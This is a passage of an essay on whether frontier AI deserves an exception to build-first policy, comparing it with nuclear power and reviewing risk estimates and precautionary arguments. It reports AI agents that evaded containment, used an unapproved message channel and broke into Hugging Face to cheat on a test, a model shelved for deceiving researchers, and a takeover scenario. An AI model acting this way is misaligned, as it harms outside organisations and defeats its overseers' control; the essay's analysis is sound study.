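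In *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016), Jessica Lovering and colleagues found that reactor construction costs rose much less in several other countries than in America and fell in South Korea, though their figures leave out interest. High costs are therefore not inevitable, but the comparison cannot isolate the effect of regulation, because South Korea also built the same designs repeatedly with the same companies. Regulation probably caused much of the increase in America, but the evidence doesn't show that it caused all of it.

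Closures of working reactors are a cleaner test of precaution because the construction money was already spent. After Fukushima, Germany shut down about half of its nuclear capacity within months. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha, 2022) estimates that coal plants and imports filled most of the gap, at a cost to society of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from early deaths caused by air pollution. In Japan, the closures made electricity more expensive, and people heated their homes less. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi, 2019) estimates that the resulting deaths in cold weather outnumbered those from the accident. In these two decisions, precaution seems to have done more harm than the danger it guarded against.

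### The permanent harm of not building

A large reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours a year. If opponents delay it for ten years and coal supplies the power instead, the rates in the table imply about 2,000 deaths, or a little over 200 if gas supplies it. Burning the coal would also release roughly 80 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

Those carbon dioxide emissions are a better example of irreversible harm than most of what appears in impact statements. Susan Solomon and colleagues calculated in *Irreversible climate change due to carbon dioxide emissions* (2009) that temperatures would fall very little for a thousand years after emissions stopped. Machines can remove the gas from the air, but even at $500 a tonne, which is less than most removal costs today, removing 80 million tonnes would cost $40 billion. That would pay for several reactors at reasonable prices, or slightly more than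 two at Vogtle's prices.

The same applies to the seventeen-year wait for the SunZia line, to the extent that fossil fuels replaced the missing wind power. Blocking a clean project can do global and permanent harm, and for decades officials had no explicit duty to analyze that harm.

Coal plants are an awkward case for build-first reasoning. They are ordinary construction, but their emissions warm the whole planet for centuries, and a presumption in favor of building everything would cover them too. The usual answer is to tax carbon or cap emissions, which is possible because scientists understand how carbon dioxide affects the climate. Each plant also adds only about one part in 5,000 to the world's yearly emissions, so governments can change course after building a few too many.

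### A premise about bounded loss

The premise that the harms of building housing and energy are reversible, local and well understood is false as first stated. Dams flood unique places, reactors leave waste for centuries, and power stations alter the climate everywhere. Poor understanding isn't unique to AI either, since officials in the 1970s misjudged both the snail darter and the future of breeder reactors. AI differs from ordinary building in degree on all three counts, and opponents of nuclear power could also claim that its harms were permanent, widespread and poorly understood.

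A narrower premise still holds. Building first is sound when the worst credible loss is limited enough that people and institutions remain to repair what they can and decide differently next time. Apartments and power lines easily meet this condition. Reactors meet it by a smaller margin, and the spread of plutonium may not meet it at all, which is a good reason to guard plutonium more strictly than ordinary building materials.

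Farber's method for dealing with unknown probabilities shows why a bound on the loss is useful. He suggests choosing the best and worst outcomes plausible enough to consider, and giving the worst a weight *α* that reflects how pessimistic the decision-maker is. If the best outcome is a gain *B* and the worst a loss *L*, building is worthwhile when *α* is below *B*/(*B* + *L*). The ordinary calculation has the same threshold, with probability in place of *α*. A moderately optimistic official can therefore approve a project without knowing the odds if *L* is about as large as *B*, but if *L* is thousands of times larger, even a very small *α* is enough to refuse it.

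Under the restated premise, a harm differs in kind, and not only in degree, when it leaves nobody able to ban its cause. Losing 45 million lives is far worse than losing 45,000, but both leave survivors who can ban whatever caused the deaths. Extinction would leave no survivors, and a dictatorship that no one could ever remove would leave people without the power to ban anything. Frontier AI would differ in kind from a reactor if it could cause either outcome. If the worst it could cause is a very large accident, the harm would differ from Banqiao and Chernobyl only in degree, though perhaps greatly.

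Because the restated premise uses the word "credible", a supporter of the exception argument needs positive reasons to think that an AI disaster could go past the point of recovery. Engineers could put a limit on a reactor accident because they knew how much radioactive material the core held and roughly how far the wind would carry it. Nobody has a comparable calculation for superintelligence, but that alone doesn't justify an exception, since opponents of almost any new technology could say the same about it.

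## Whether the harms of frontier AI are irreversible, global and poorly understood

After most of the harms that people expect from AI, governments could still repair much of the damage and ban whatever caused it. The argument for treating frontier AI as an exception depends on the few harms after which they might not be able to.

| Harm | Can people undo it? | How far could it spread? | How well do people understand it? |
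|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty products | Mostly, but not deaths | The product's users | Fairly well |
| Job loss | Partly | Worldwide, but unevenly | The causes well, the scale poorly |
| Cyberattacks | Mostly, but not leaks of private data | Worldwide | Fairly well |
| Help with biological weapons | Not the deaths | Worldwide | The diseases well, AI's contribution poorly |
| Publication of model weights | Not the publication, but perhaps the resulting harm | Worldwide | Partly |
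| Loss of control | Anything from easily to never | Anything from one company to everyone | Poorly |
| Lasting concentration of power | Possibly never | One country or the world | Partly |

### From faulty chatbots to permanent rule

A chatbot can permanently harm a user by giving bad medical advice or by flattering a troubled person into a delusion. But its maker can change it within days, and the victim's family can sue. People seem to be better at correcting such harms than at foreseeing them. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) point out that the harm from flattering chatbots surprised most observers, while AI manipulation of elections, which many had predicted, had not happened. They add that Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast of AI's technical progress proved remarkably accurate, but his predictions about its effects on society did not.

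Job loss can also do lasting harm, since someone who loses a career at fifty may never find an equally good one. But governments can pay benefits or tax the companies that profit, and change these policies if they fail. So far the losses look limited. In May, Thompson (2026) noted in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that American unemployment was still under 5 percent and that employment and wages were rising even for radiologists, whose work had seemed easy to automate.

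Cyberattacks can spread around the world quickly and still be mostly reversible. In 2017 the NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine to companies in dozens of countries and did about $10 billion of damage. The shipping company Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days. AI could make such attacks more common and help criminals aim them at hospitals or power grids, where a long outage would kill people. Even then, engineers could restore the systems and fix the flaw.

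The deaths in a pandemic are irreversible, but societies can recover. They did after the influenza of 1918, which killed perhaps 50 million people, though an engineered disease could be far deadlier. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 reply to Thompson published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI may make the information needed for an attack easier to get, but that attackers also need materials, specialized equipment and practical skill. Governments can intervene there, for example by screening synthetic biology orders. The case for precaution here rests mostly on expected loss, because even a terrible pandemic would probably leave people able to respond.

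Publishing a model's weights is irreversible. It does no harm in itself, but users can then remove the safeguards by training the model further. The added danger depends on what other models are available. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that the models anyone can get are at most a few months behind the best. If another developer would publish an equally capable model in six months, publishing today adds six months of misuse rather than a permanent danger. But every developer can make the same argument, and together they could make a dangerous ability permanently available even though each decision seemed to matter little.

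Loss of control and lasting concentration of power are the two harms that might leave nobody able to ban what caused them. Dictatorships have so far ended when the ruler died, the army changed sides or a foreign power won a war. People understand that history well, but it includes no dictator who could rule without human soldiers, which is the kind Buterin fears. Thompson describes a related fear that the first country with AI that could improve itself would gain a durable advantage over all the others. "Loss of control" can mean anything from an AI agent deleting the wrong files to the end of human rule, so it matters which of these someone has in mind.

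### Where the ability to reverse is lost

A company usually trains a new model, uses it internally, then releases it to customers through its own servers and, in some cases, publishes the weights. After training, the company can easily reverse the decision to train by deleting the model, although deletion doesn't erase what the researchers learned or help if a thief has already copied the weights.

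In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the company confirmed the decision was for safety reasons. According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, the model had tried to deceive researchers during internal tests and had acted beyond its assigned tasks. Holding it back presumably cost OpenAI some sales, but the company could still repair the model or train another. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI #195*. This is a good example of option value, because OpenAI learned something from the tests while it could still act on it.

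Releasing a model is hard to reverse. A company can switch off a model on its own servers, but customers come to depend on it, and rivals can copy some of its abilities by training their own models on its answers. When OpenAI removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users complained that it restored the model for paying subscribers within days. A company could ignore complaints in an emergency, but that would be much harder if hospitals and banks had built their work around the model. The decision to release a model is impossible to take back only if the company publishes its weights.

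An AI agent that can send messages, run code or move money may do permanent harm while the company still has the only copy of the model. Deleting the model prevents further harm but does not undo the harm already done. If a model can act outside the company's control, the company may therefore lose the ability to reverse the model's effects during internal use, or even during training.

### The July 2026 incident

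In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into other organizations' computer systems during internal testing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account. Researchers were testing how well several models could exploit software flaws, with the usual safeguards reduced and controls meant to keep the agents off the internet. The agents got around those controls, exchanged messages through an unapproved channel, and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share AI models. An experimental model that OpenAI never intended to release was mainly responsible.

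The agents also got into accounts on four other services, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says rogue AI agent attack hit other companies* (2026). Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that thousands of agents took part and exchanged more than 70,000 messages.

No human told the agents to attack Hugging Face. They were mostly trying to cheat on their test by finding the answers elsewhere. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed during the attack came from those 198. Most of the agents already had the right answer. But some had read in a public description of the test that the grader would also check how they found the answer, and they carried on. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the attack did not raise their scores.

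Much of the damage was reversible, because companies can replace stolen passwords and rebuild servers. But agents also copied some private test data into a public dataset, which can't be undone. The consequences of that leak are probably minor, and OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

The slow response is more worrying. An agent first reached the internet without permission on May 26, and one team at OpenAI noticed some of this activity within days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on June 27, but the staff on duty decided the test could continue. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI did not work out that its own agents were responsible until July 20, 55 days after the first unauthorized access.

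The same account also supports the view that AI is controllable. OpenAI already had software that reads its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not applied it to these tests. The company later found that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Models were also over 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding systems when OpenAI ran them with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT. After the break-in, OpenAI quarantined the experimental model's weights, paused some of its training and tightened its monitoring. This response resembles the inquiry into the Comet crashes, but followed a much less harmful failure.

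But the investigators could learn so much because the agents wrote down their plans in words people could read. A model that concealed its reasoning would have left much less evidence. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study how AI might escape human control, examined the incident independently. According to Axios, researchers think better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, by one of the outside investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot that might be the last one people get.

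The incident is strong evidence that AI agents can cause unintended harm outside the company that made them, before any release and for weeks without anyone understanding what is happening. A rule that required inspecting models only before release would have missed it. The incident is much weaker evidence for irreversible catastrophe. OpenAI stopped the agents soon after it understood what they were doing, and its *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* describes the attack as the most severe activity of this kind that it has found from its models. To cause an irreversible catastrophe, an AI system would also have to survive a determined attempt to shut it down and defeat the people making that attempt.

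### Estimates of the chance of catastrophe

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024), the largest survey of experts, covered 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The mean was about 16 percent, because a minority gave very high figures.

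These answers are less reliable than the size of the survey suggests. The median rose to 10 percent when the question was limited to extinction caused by a failure to control AI, which cannot be more likely than extinction caused by AI in any way. The researchers also expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2047, but did not expect full automation of every occupation until 2116. Only about 15 percent of those invited took part. Building AI does not make someone good at forecasting, and few of the respondents had probably thought about these questions for long.

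Ezra Karger and colleagues used a more careful method in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). They brought together 89 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting political and economic events, and 80 experts on various dangers. The participants made estimates, argued in teams for several months and revised their numbers. The median superforecaster's final estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38 percent, while the median AI expert's was 3 percent.

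A good forecasting record on elections and wars may not carry over to AI. The superforecasters in the tournament gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6 percent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups had underestimated the speed of progress, the superforecasters more so. But someone could raise their estimate of how fast AI will progress without raising their estimate of how dangerous it will be.

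Further argument hardly narrowed the gap. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Josh Rosenberg and colleagues had 11 skeptics and 11 worried participants discuss AI risk for eight weeks. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. The groups were much closer when asked about the next thousand years. The skeptics gave a 30 percent chance that AI would lead to extinction or some other extremely bad outcome, and the worried group gave 40 percent. They disagreed mainly about how soon AI would become powerful enough to cause such outcomes and how long people would have to adapt.

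Some people who work on the problem now give much higher figures for the near future. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 percent, although he judged current models to be low-risk. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, said in Toronto in November that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). Christiano gave no number, and a takeover would not necessarily kill everyone. Both men know the technology well, but these are their personal judgments, and they may have chosen their careers because they were already worried.

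The spread matters because the estimates fall on both sides of the probability at which the decision changes. For example, that threshold is 1 percent when the loss is 99 times as large as the gain. The superforecasters' estimate is below 1 percent, while the AI experts' estimate and the survey's median are above it. Their average would be well above 1 percent, which justifies taking the danger seriously, though deep uncertainty remains a reason not to treat any of these numbers as a measurement.

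### AI as normal technology

Thompson thinks the most urgent arguments about AI policy depend on whether AI is "normal". The word comes from Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They mean that AI is a tool which people can and should keep under control, and that doing so requires neither drastic laws nor scientific breakthroughs. The word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant, since they compare it to electricity and the internet.

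Their argument begins with how long a new technology takes to spread from the laboratory to the rest of society. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people adopt the products, and organizations and laws change enough to make full use of them. Every stage takes time, and a more capable model shortens only some of them. For example, American air traffic controllers still use mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the benefits of replacing it are well known. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a slide presentation of the argument, Narayanan therefore expects AI to transform society "over decades". On catastrophic risks, he says that "we have work to do but we're on track".

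The slow route also gives people many chances to intervene. An AI system that improved its own design would not automatically gain a factory, a bank account or permission to run a power station. Much of its power would depend on what people and institutions let it do. Narayanan and Kapoor think that developers can keep AI under control even if they never make its goals match human ones, just as a bank can limit what employees do without knowing their intentions.

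Slow adoption does not protect against misuse, because criminals don't have to wait for a hospital or a ministry to change its procedures. On misuse, Kapoor and Narayanan instead consider whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more. For years, automated tools have been far better than unaided humans at finding software flaws, and anyone can download them. They became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. The change was painful, and for a while teenagers could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines, but governments did not have to restrict computers.

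Their main remedy is resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. A hospital with good backups is safer whoever attacks it and whatever model the attacker uses. Resilience is a serious answer to the complaint that AI is poorly understood, because it doesn't require anyone to predict which system will do the harm. Keeping dangerous AI out of the wrong hands, by contrast, depends on a single barrier, which would fail if somebody found a much cheaper way to train models.

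Kapoor and Narayanan explain why governments neglect resilience much as critics of vetocracy would. Resilience requires legislatures, agencies and local bodies to work together, which decades of accumulated veto points have made difficult in the United States. A president acting alone can restrict a handful of AI companies, so restriction is tempting even where it would work less well. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right, abundance supporters who fear AI should spend at least as much effort on repairing ordinary government as on arguing for an exception.

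The normal-technology view is persuasive about the most likely future, but much less so about unlikely, extreme outcomes. Narayanan and Kapoor say that they describe the median outcome and have not tried to assign probabilities to others. Someone can agree with them about the median and still fear a 3 percent chance of something far worse. Resilience would help greatly against a cyberattack and somewhat against a pandemic, but not against a catastrophe that makes recovery impossible.

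The July incident also exposed a weak point in Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. They wrote in their 2025 guide that AI's benefits and risks arise when companies deploy it, not when they develop it, but the main model in the Hugging Face attack was still in development. They could reasonably reply that an agent with a route to the internet is in effect deployed, and that the failure was in ordinary security, which OpenAI has since improved. But that reply moves control from product release back to the laboratory, where supporters of the exception argument have always wanted it.

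### How the view has changed

Narayanan and Kapoor have become more interested in recursive self-improvement. In 2025 they thought that AI researchers were nowhere close to it, and that it would not lead to superintelligence anyway because the obstacles outside the laboratory would remain. They conceded in a footnote that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happened. They also thought that if they were wrong, they would probably be completely wrong rather than slightly wrong.

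In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 lecture to AI researchers, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework as correct "unless and until" the pattern breaks, for example through self-improvement. He said he took the possibility seriously but was not losing much sleep over it. By November, as described in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) had founded a research organization that will, among other things, measure progress toward self-improvement. In their first test, AI agents attempted open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. The test used mid-2026 models, which newer ones have already overtaken, so the researchers plan to repeat it regularly.

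Others expect self-improvement soon. Thompson quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who estimates a 60 percent chance of reaching it by 2028. Clark's company would profit from the breakthrough, but it also knows better than outsiders how much of its own research is already done by AI. Both sides now agree that the possibility deserves attention, but they disagree about how likely it is and whether it would overcome the obstacles outside the laboratory.

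### Pinker and the story of extinction

The psychologist Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, distinguishes AI safety from AI doom. He criticizes *AI 2027*, a forecast from April 2025 that Alexander helped to write. In one of its endings, a superintelligent AI waits until people believe it is safe. It brings cures for most diseases, ends poverty, and covers much of the land with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it decides that humans are in the way and kills nearly all of them with biological weapons.

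Pinker has doubted such scenarios since his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. He points out that the forecast is more than a thought experiment, since Alexander has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three. The forecasters considered 2027 the single most likely year for the breakthroughs, though their median dates were somewhat later. When Pinker wrote, 2027 was about six weeks away. He refused Alexander's challenge to a public debate with money at stake because he considers competitive debates a poor way to find the truth.

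Each step added to a story makes the whole less likely, which is a good statistical reason to distrust one this detailed. This ending requires an AI to become far more capable than people, acquire aims that conflict with human survival, hide them from everyone who tests it, gain control of factories and laboratories, and then succeed in its attack. If each of the five steps had an even chance once the earlier ones had happened, the whole sequence would have a chance of about 3 percent, though a vivid story can easily feel much more probable than that.

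The objection is not decisive, because the 3 percent chance of extinction from the same calculation is still above Aaronson's limit of 2 percent. The story is also only one route to disaster, and the others add to the total risk. A skeptic therefore has to argue that at least one step common to most routes is very unlikely. The best candidates are that an AI would acquire such aims and that it could hide them. If either has only a one-in-a-thousand chance, any route that depends on it can be no more likely than that, whatever the odds of the other steps.

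### What would favor each side

Ordinary economic statistics are poor evidence in this dispute. Thompson observes that average growth and low unemployment fit the normal-technology view. They fit the rival view almost as well, because people who expect a sudden leap in AI also expect the economy to look fairly ordinary until shortly before it. If 2027 passes without a catastrophe, that would not refute *AI 2027*, since its authors gave later median dates and its story ends in 2030. But if the breakthroughs have not come by the end of 2027, that should lower confidence in their timing.

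Progress toward self-improvement is a better test. The worried side's case would be much stronger if experts began accepting AI agents' open-ended research and AI then improved faster than extra chips and staff could explain. Narayanan and Kapoor's case would be stronger if agents kept failing at such research while excelling at tasks with easily checked answers, or if research sped up inside the laboratories but little outside them changed any faster.

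Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained teams of humans at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If AI clearly beat those teams at either task, that would suggest there is more room to exceed human ability than Narayanan and Kapoor think. Superhuman persuasion would matter more, because their case relies on people continuing to decide what AI may do.

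The participants in Rosenberg's study looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the most informative would be a finding by METR or a similar group that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The July incident involved some of the necessary abilities, such as gaining access to other people's computers, but fell short of that standard. A repeat at a company with the new monitoring in place would be more alarming than the original, because it would mean the obvious fix had failed. Several years of stronger models and fewer incidents would suggest less risk, as long as investigators could rule out that the models had become better at hiding.

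Ruling that out is difficult but not hopeless. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could only talk to the model and had no access to its weights or training data, failed. Researchers could repeat this exercise with each new generation of models. If outside teams kept finding the planted goals, that would be good reason to doubt that a dangerous model could fool everyone. If they began to fail, developers would learn from a fault they had planted themselves that their tests no longer worked.

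## The objection that the argument would block any new technology

No audit can show that an AI model has no chance at all of causing a catastrophe. But nobody can show this about a new vaccine or a new breed of wheat either, so critics suspect that the exception argument has no natural stopping place. This is the proves-too-much objection, which holds that an argument must be faulty if the same reasoning would also justify conclusions that nobody accepts. In this case it takes the form of a reductio ad absurdum, which refutes a claim by drawing an absurd conclusion from it:

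1. Suppose that any chance of an irreversible catastrophe is enough to justify holding a technology back.
2. Every new technology has some such chance, however small.
3. So governments should hold back every new technology.
4. That is absurd, so the supposition is false.

The objection is valid, but it refutes only people who think that any chance of catastrophe is enough to block a technology. Few say so outright, though Druzin and colleagues come close when they base a legal duty on a risk that is merely above zero. They also cite better evidence, a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Immunologists are unlikely to report similar concern about vaccines, so an argument based on this kind of evidence would not block every new technology.

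### Pascal's wager and the paralysis argument

The philosophical version of the objection comes from Manson. *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) explains that he breaks every precautionary principle into three parts: the damage it is meant to prevent, how much people must know about the link between an activity and that damage, and the remedy. If the damage is a catastrophe and a bare possibility counts as enough knowledge, Manson calls the result the "catastrophe principle".

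Manson compares this reasoning to Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that people should believe in God because the possible loss from not believing is so great. But there might instead be a God who rewards people for following the evidence and punishes those who believe out of prudence, so the same reasoning supports both belief and unbelief. Manson argues that a precaution might also lead to catastrophe. Giving up fossil fuels might prevent a climate disaster, or it might cause an economic collapse that ends in nuclear war. A ban on AI might likewise lead to a catastrophe of its own.

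This is a more serious objection than the reductio. Someone willing to live without new technology could accept the reductio's conclusion, but even that person could not follow the catastrophe principle, because it also rules out the ban.

Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, makes a similar argument about everyday risks. One of his examples is a proposal to cut the arsenic allowed in American drinking water from 50 to 10 parts per billion. Keeping the old limit might kill more than 100 people a year in the worst case. The new limit would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as six lives. Spending on regulation also makes people poorer, and poorer people die younger. Estimates of this effect range from one death for every $7 million spent to one for every $50 million, so the new limit might kill between 4 and nearly 30 people a year. Some households might also switch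 to private wells, which can contain more arsenic. A regulator who must avoid anything that might kill can neither tighten the limit nor leave it alone, which is why Sunstein says the strong precautionary principle "leads in no direction at all".

One reply is that doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, so the risks of a technology should count for more than the risks of going without it. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Steel rejects this as a defense of regulation, because a government also acts when it passes a regulation. If a regulation drives people to dirtier wells, for example, the government has helped cause the harm.

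Sunstein assumes that his opponents require at least a minimal scientific case for a risk, since otherwise anyone's fantasy would be enough to block a technology. He proposes weighing the risks of a technology against the risks of restricting it, with careful attention to unlikely catastrophes. Supporters of the exception argument can accept this, because they need to claim only that building frontier AI without restraint is more dangerous than the restraint they propose.

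Some opponents of an AI pause base the objection on history. They argue that major technologies have always destroyed the world as people of the time knew it. Farming ended the hunter-gatherers' way of life and wiped out entire cultures, yet hardly anyone now wishes that someone had stopped it. But people survived the spread of farming and could still change how they lived, which weakens the comparison. Its defenders sometimes reply that AI systems would survive us and could carry on civilization. That reply depends on a judgment about what is worth preserving, and someone can reject that judgment without regretting the spread of farming.

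The same opponents compare a pause on AI to a pause on electricity in 1880. If AI soon drives most economic growth, stopping it would stop progress in nearly everything else. This form of the objection is more serious because it doesn't depend on anyone holding an absurd general rule. But how much progress would stop depends on the measure. A limit on training more capable models would still let people use existing ones, which could change a great deal.

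### Comparing expected losses

People who worry about a disaster often ignore how likely it is, which Sunstein calls probability neglect. He notes that during the sniper attacks around Washington in October 2002, residents took precautions that the odds did not justify, including some that involved extra driving and probably put them in more danger.

Weighing the odds answers the simplest form of the objection. Alexander's example is a vaccine with a one-in-100-billion chance of catastrophe. If the catastrophe killed all eight billion people alive, the expected toll would be 0.08 deaths. A 10 percent chance of the same catastrophe from AI would have an expected toll of 800 million deaths.

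| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths among people now alive | Expected loss counting 10^16 future lives |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, 1 in 100 billion | 0.08 | 100,000 |
| AI, 0.38 percent (the superforecasters' median) | 30 million | 38 trillion |
| AI, 10 percent | 800 million | 1,000 trillion |

Suppose a government will pay $10 million to prevent one death, a figure in the range American agencies use. Eliminating the vaccine's risk would then be worth $800,000, far less than a large clinical trial costs. Eliminating a 10 percent risk from AI would be worth $8,000 trillion, or about seventy years of world output. The same cost-benefit test that approves the vaccine therefore gives a reason to worry about AI, even at the superforecasters' much lower estimate.

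The objection applies again when people count future generations. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has pointed out that if a billion people could live on Earth at any one time for another billion years, and each lived for a century, there would be 10^16 future lives. A one-in-100-billion chance of losing them all is an expected loss of 100,000 lives, which the government in the example would pay $1 trillion to avoid. A vaccine that carried this risk would therefore fail the test even if it would save 50,000 people.

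Counting future lives also makes it impossible to prove a vaccine safe enough. Suppose a vaccine would save 1,000 people. If only people alive today count, it is worth using as long as the chance of catastrophe is below one in eight million. If future lives count as well, the chance must be below one in ten trillion, which no trial could establish.

Someone who counts future lives can answer by using Manson's objection in the vaccine's favor. A healthier population with more practice at making vaccines might be slightly more likely to survive the next plague. If that lowers the chance of extinction by two in 100 billion, the vaccine saves 100,000 more expected lives than it loses. Nobody knows whether the vaccine would have that effect. *AI Risk Is Not a Pascal's Wager* observes that people can reason fairly well about a chance of one in 100, and with practice about one in 10,000, but not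 about one in a billion. When the guesses on both sides are that poor, it makes sense to decide by the benefits people can measure.

This answer doesn't justify ignoring the danger from AI, because most published estimates of it are between about 0.1 and 20 percent. Those estimates may be badly wrong, but they are in the range where evidence and argument can change a reasonable person's mind. Still, the answer depends on ignoring some tiny probabilities. Supporters of the exception need a rule for doing that if they appeal to the whole human future, but not if they count only living people.

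### A probability floor

The obvious rule is to ignore any risk whose probability is below a fixed level. Philosophers call this a *de minimis* condition, after the legal maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles. Hopster finds the general idea, under various names, in the work of several defenders of precaution, including Henry Shue, who calls it an "anti-paranoia requirement".

Suppose the floor is a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. The vaccine falls well below it, and nearly every published estimate puts AI above it. But a company could get around a fixed floor by dividing a dangerous project into 1,000 stages, each with a 0.9-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. The project as a whole would still have a chance of about one in 1,100.

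A precautionary rule with no allowance for acceptable risk would let any increase in the chance of catastrophe, however tiny, outweigh any benefit. But *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* sets out to prove that each of two kinds of allowance violates a condition that any good rule for choosing between risky policies should meet. The proof does not apply to some interpretations of the principle, and philosophers still argue over results like this. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, answers an earlier argument by Martin Peterson that the principle conflicts with other requirements of rational choice.

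The best reason for setting a minimum probability is that people can't reliably estimate very small chances. This reason is principled but doesn't give an exact threshold, since estimates become meaningless gradually, somewhere between one in 10,000 and one in a billion. Opponents of nuclear power would have met any threshold in that range. In 1975 a government study put the chance of a core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, which comes to about an 18 percent chance of at least one meltdown among 100 reactors over forty years. But opponents could not show a similar chance that a meltdown would leave nobody able to ban reactors. A minimum probability therefore excludes fantasies, but separating AI from reactors also requires a condition on the size of the loss.

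Steel also objects that if the precaution's own dangers are above the floor, the rule recommends both taking the precaution and avoiding it. A ban on reactors, for example, might expose more people to coal smoke. A fixed floor therefore excludes the imaginary catastrophes in Manson's objection, but not the real ones that Sunstein says precautions can cause.

### Mechanisms and experts

Another response to the objection is to require an account of how the catastrophe would happen. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes a version by David Resnik, who would take reasonable measures against threats that are plausible and serious. A threat is plausible if scientific arguments, such as precedents or analogies with known cases, support it. Resnik distinguishes plausibility from probability, so a threat can count as plausible even if almost nobody expects it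 to happen.

Requiring a mechanism is principled because other people can check it. The requirement excludes the vaccine, since nobody can describe how an ordinary vaccine would kill everyone, but it does not exclude nuclear power, whose opponents could describe a meltdown in detail. Frontier AI only partly meets the requirement, because the steps from something like the July 2026 incident to extinction are still conjecture.

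It is hard to decide how much evidence a precautionary rule should require. Turner and Hartzell point out that the more evidence it requires, the less it applies where the science is uncertain, which is where people wanted to use it. If a vague outline of a danger were enough, almost anything would qualify, but if supporters of precaution had to explain every step, the dangers that Nielsen thinks only a superintelligence could discover would never qualify.

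*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* argues that there is no reason to be more than 90 percent sure that AI will advance at a pace people can survive. The economist Robin Hanson objects that this appeals only to uncertainty, while the feared disaster depends on several further assumptions. He is right that uncertainty about speed does not establish those assumptions. But a skeptic who thinks the risk is negligible rather than 10 percent also needs reasons, and would do best to dispute a particular assumption.

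A third repair is to act only on dangers that informed experts take seriously. This is reasonable because experts know things that outsiders don't, and surveys can show how far they disagree. But some experts also opposed nuclear power. In 1975 more than 2,000 scientists signed a petition calling for a drastic cut in reactor construction, though another group, including several Nobel laureates, had publicly defended nuclear power. The next year three engineers resigned from General Electric's nuclear division because they considered reactors unsafe, much as Coxon later left Anthropic.

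Alarm among experts is therefore too common to justify an exception. The kind of harm they fear is more informative. The engineers feared accidents that might kill thousands of people. AI researchers in the large 2024 survey gave a median estimate of 5 percent for the chance of human extinction or something equally permanent. Even if that figure is several times too high, opponents of reactors had no comparable estimate.

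### Gardiner's conditions

Stephen Gardiner tries to say when people can reasonably follow maximin, which ignores probabilities and avoids the worst case. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he adopts Rawls's conditions and adds that the outcomes must be "realistic". His everyday example is buying insurance. A householder accepts the minor loss of a premium to avoid an unbearable loss that could really happen.

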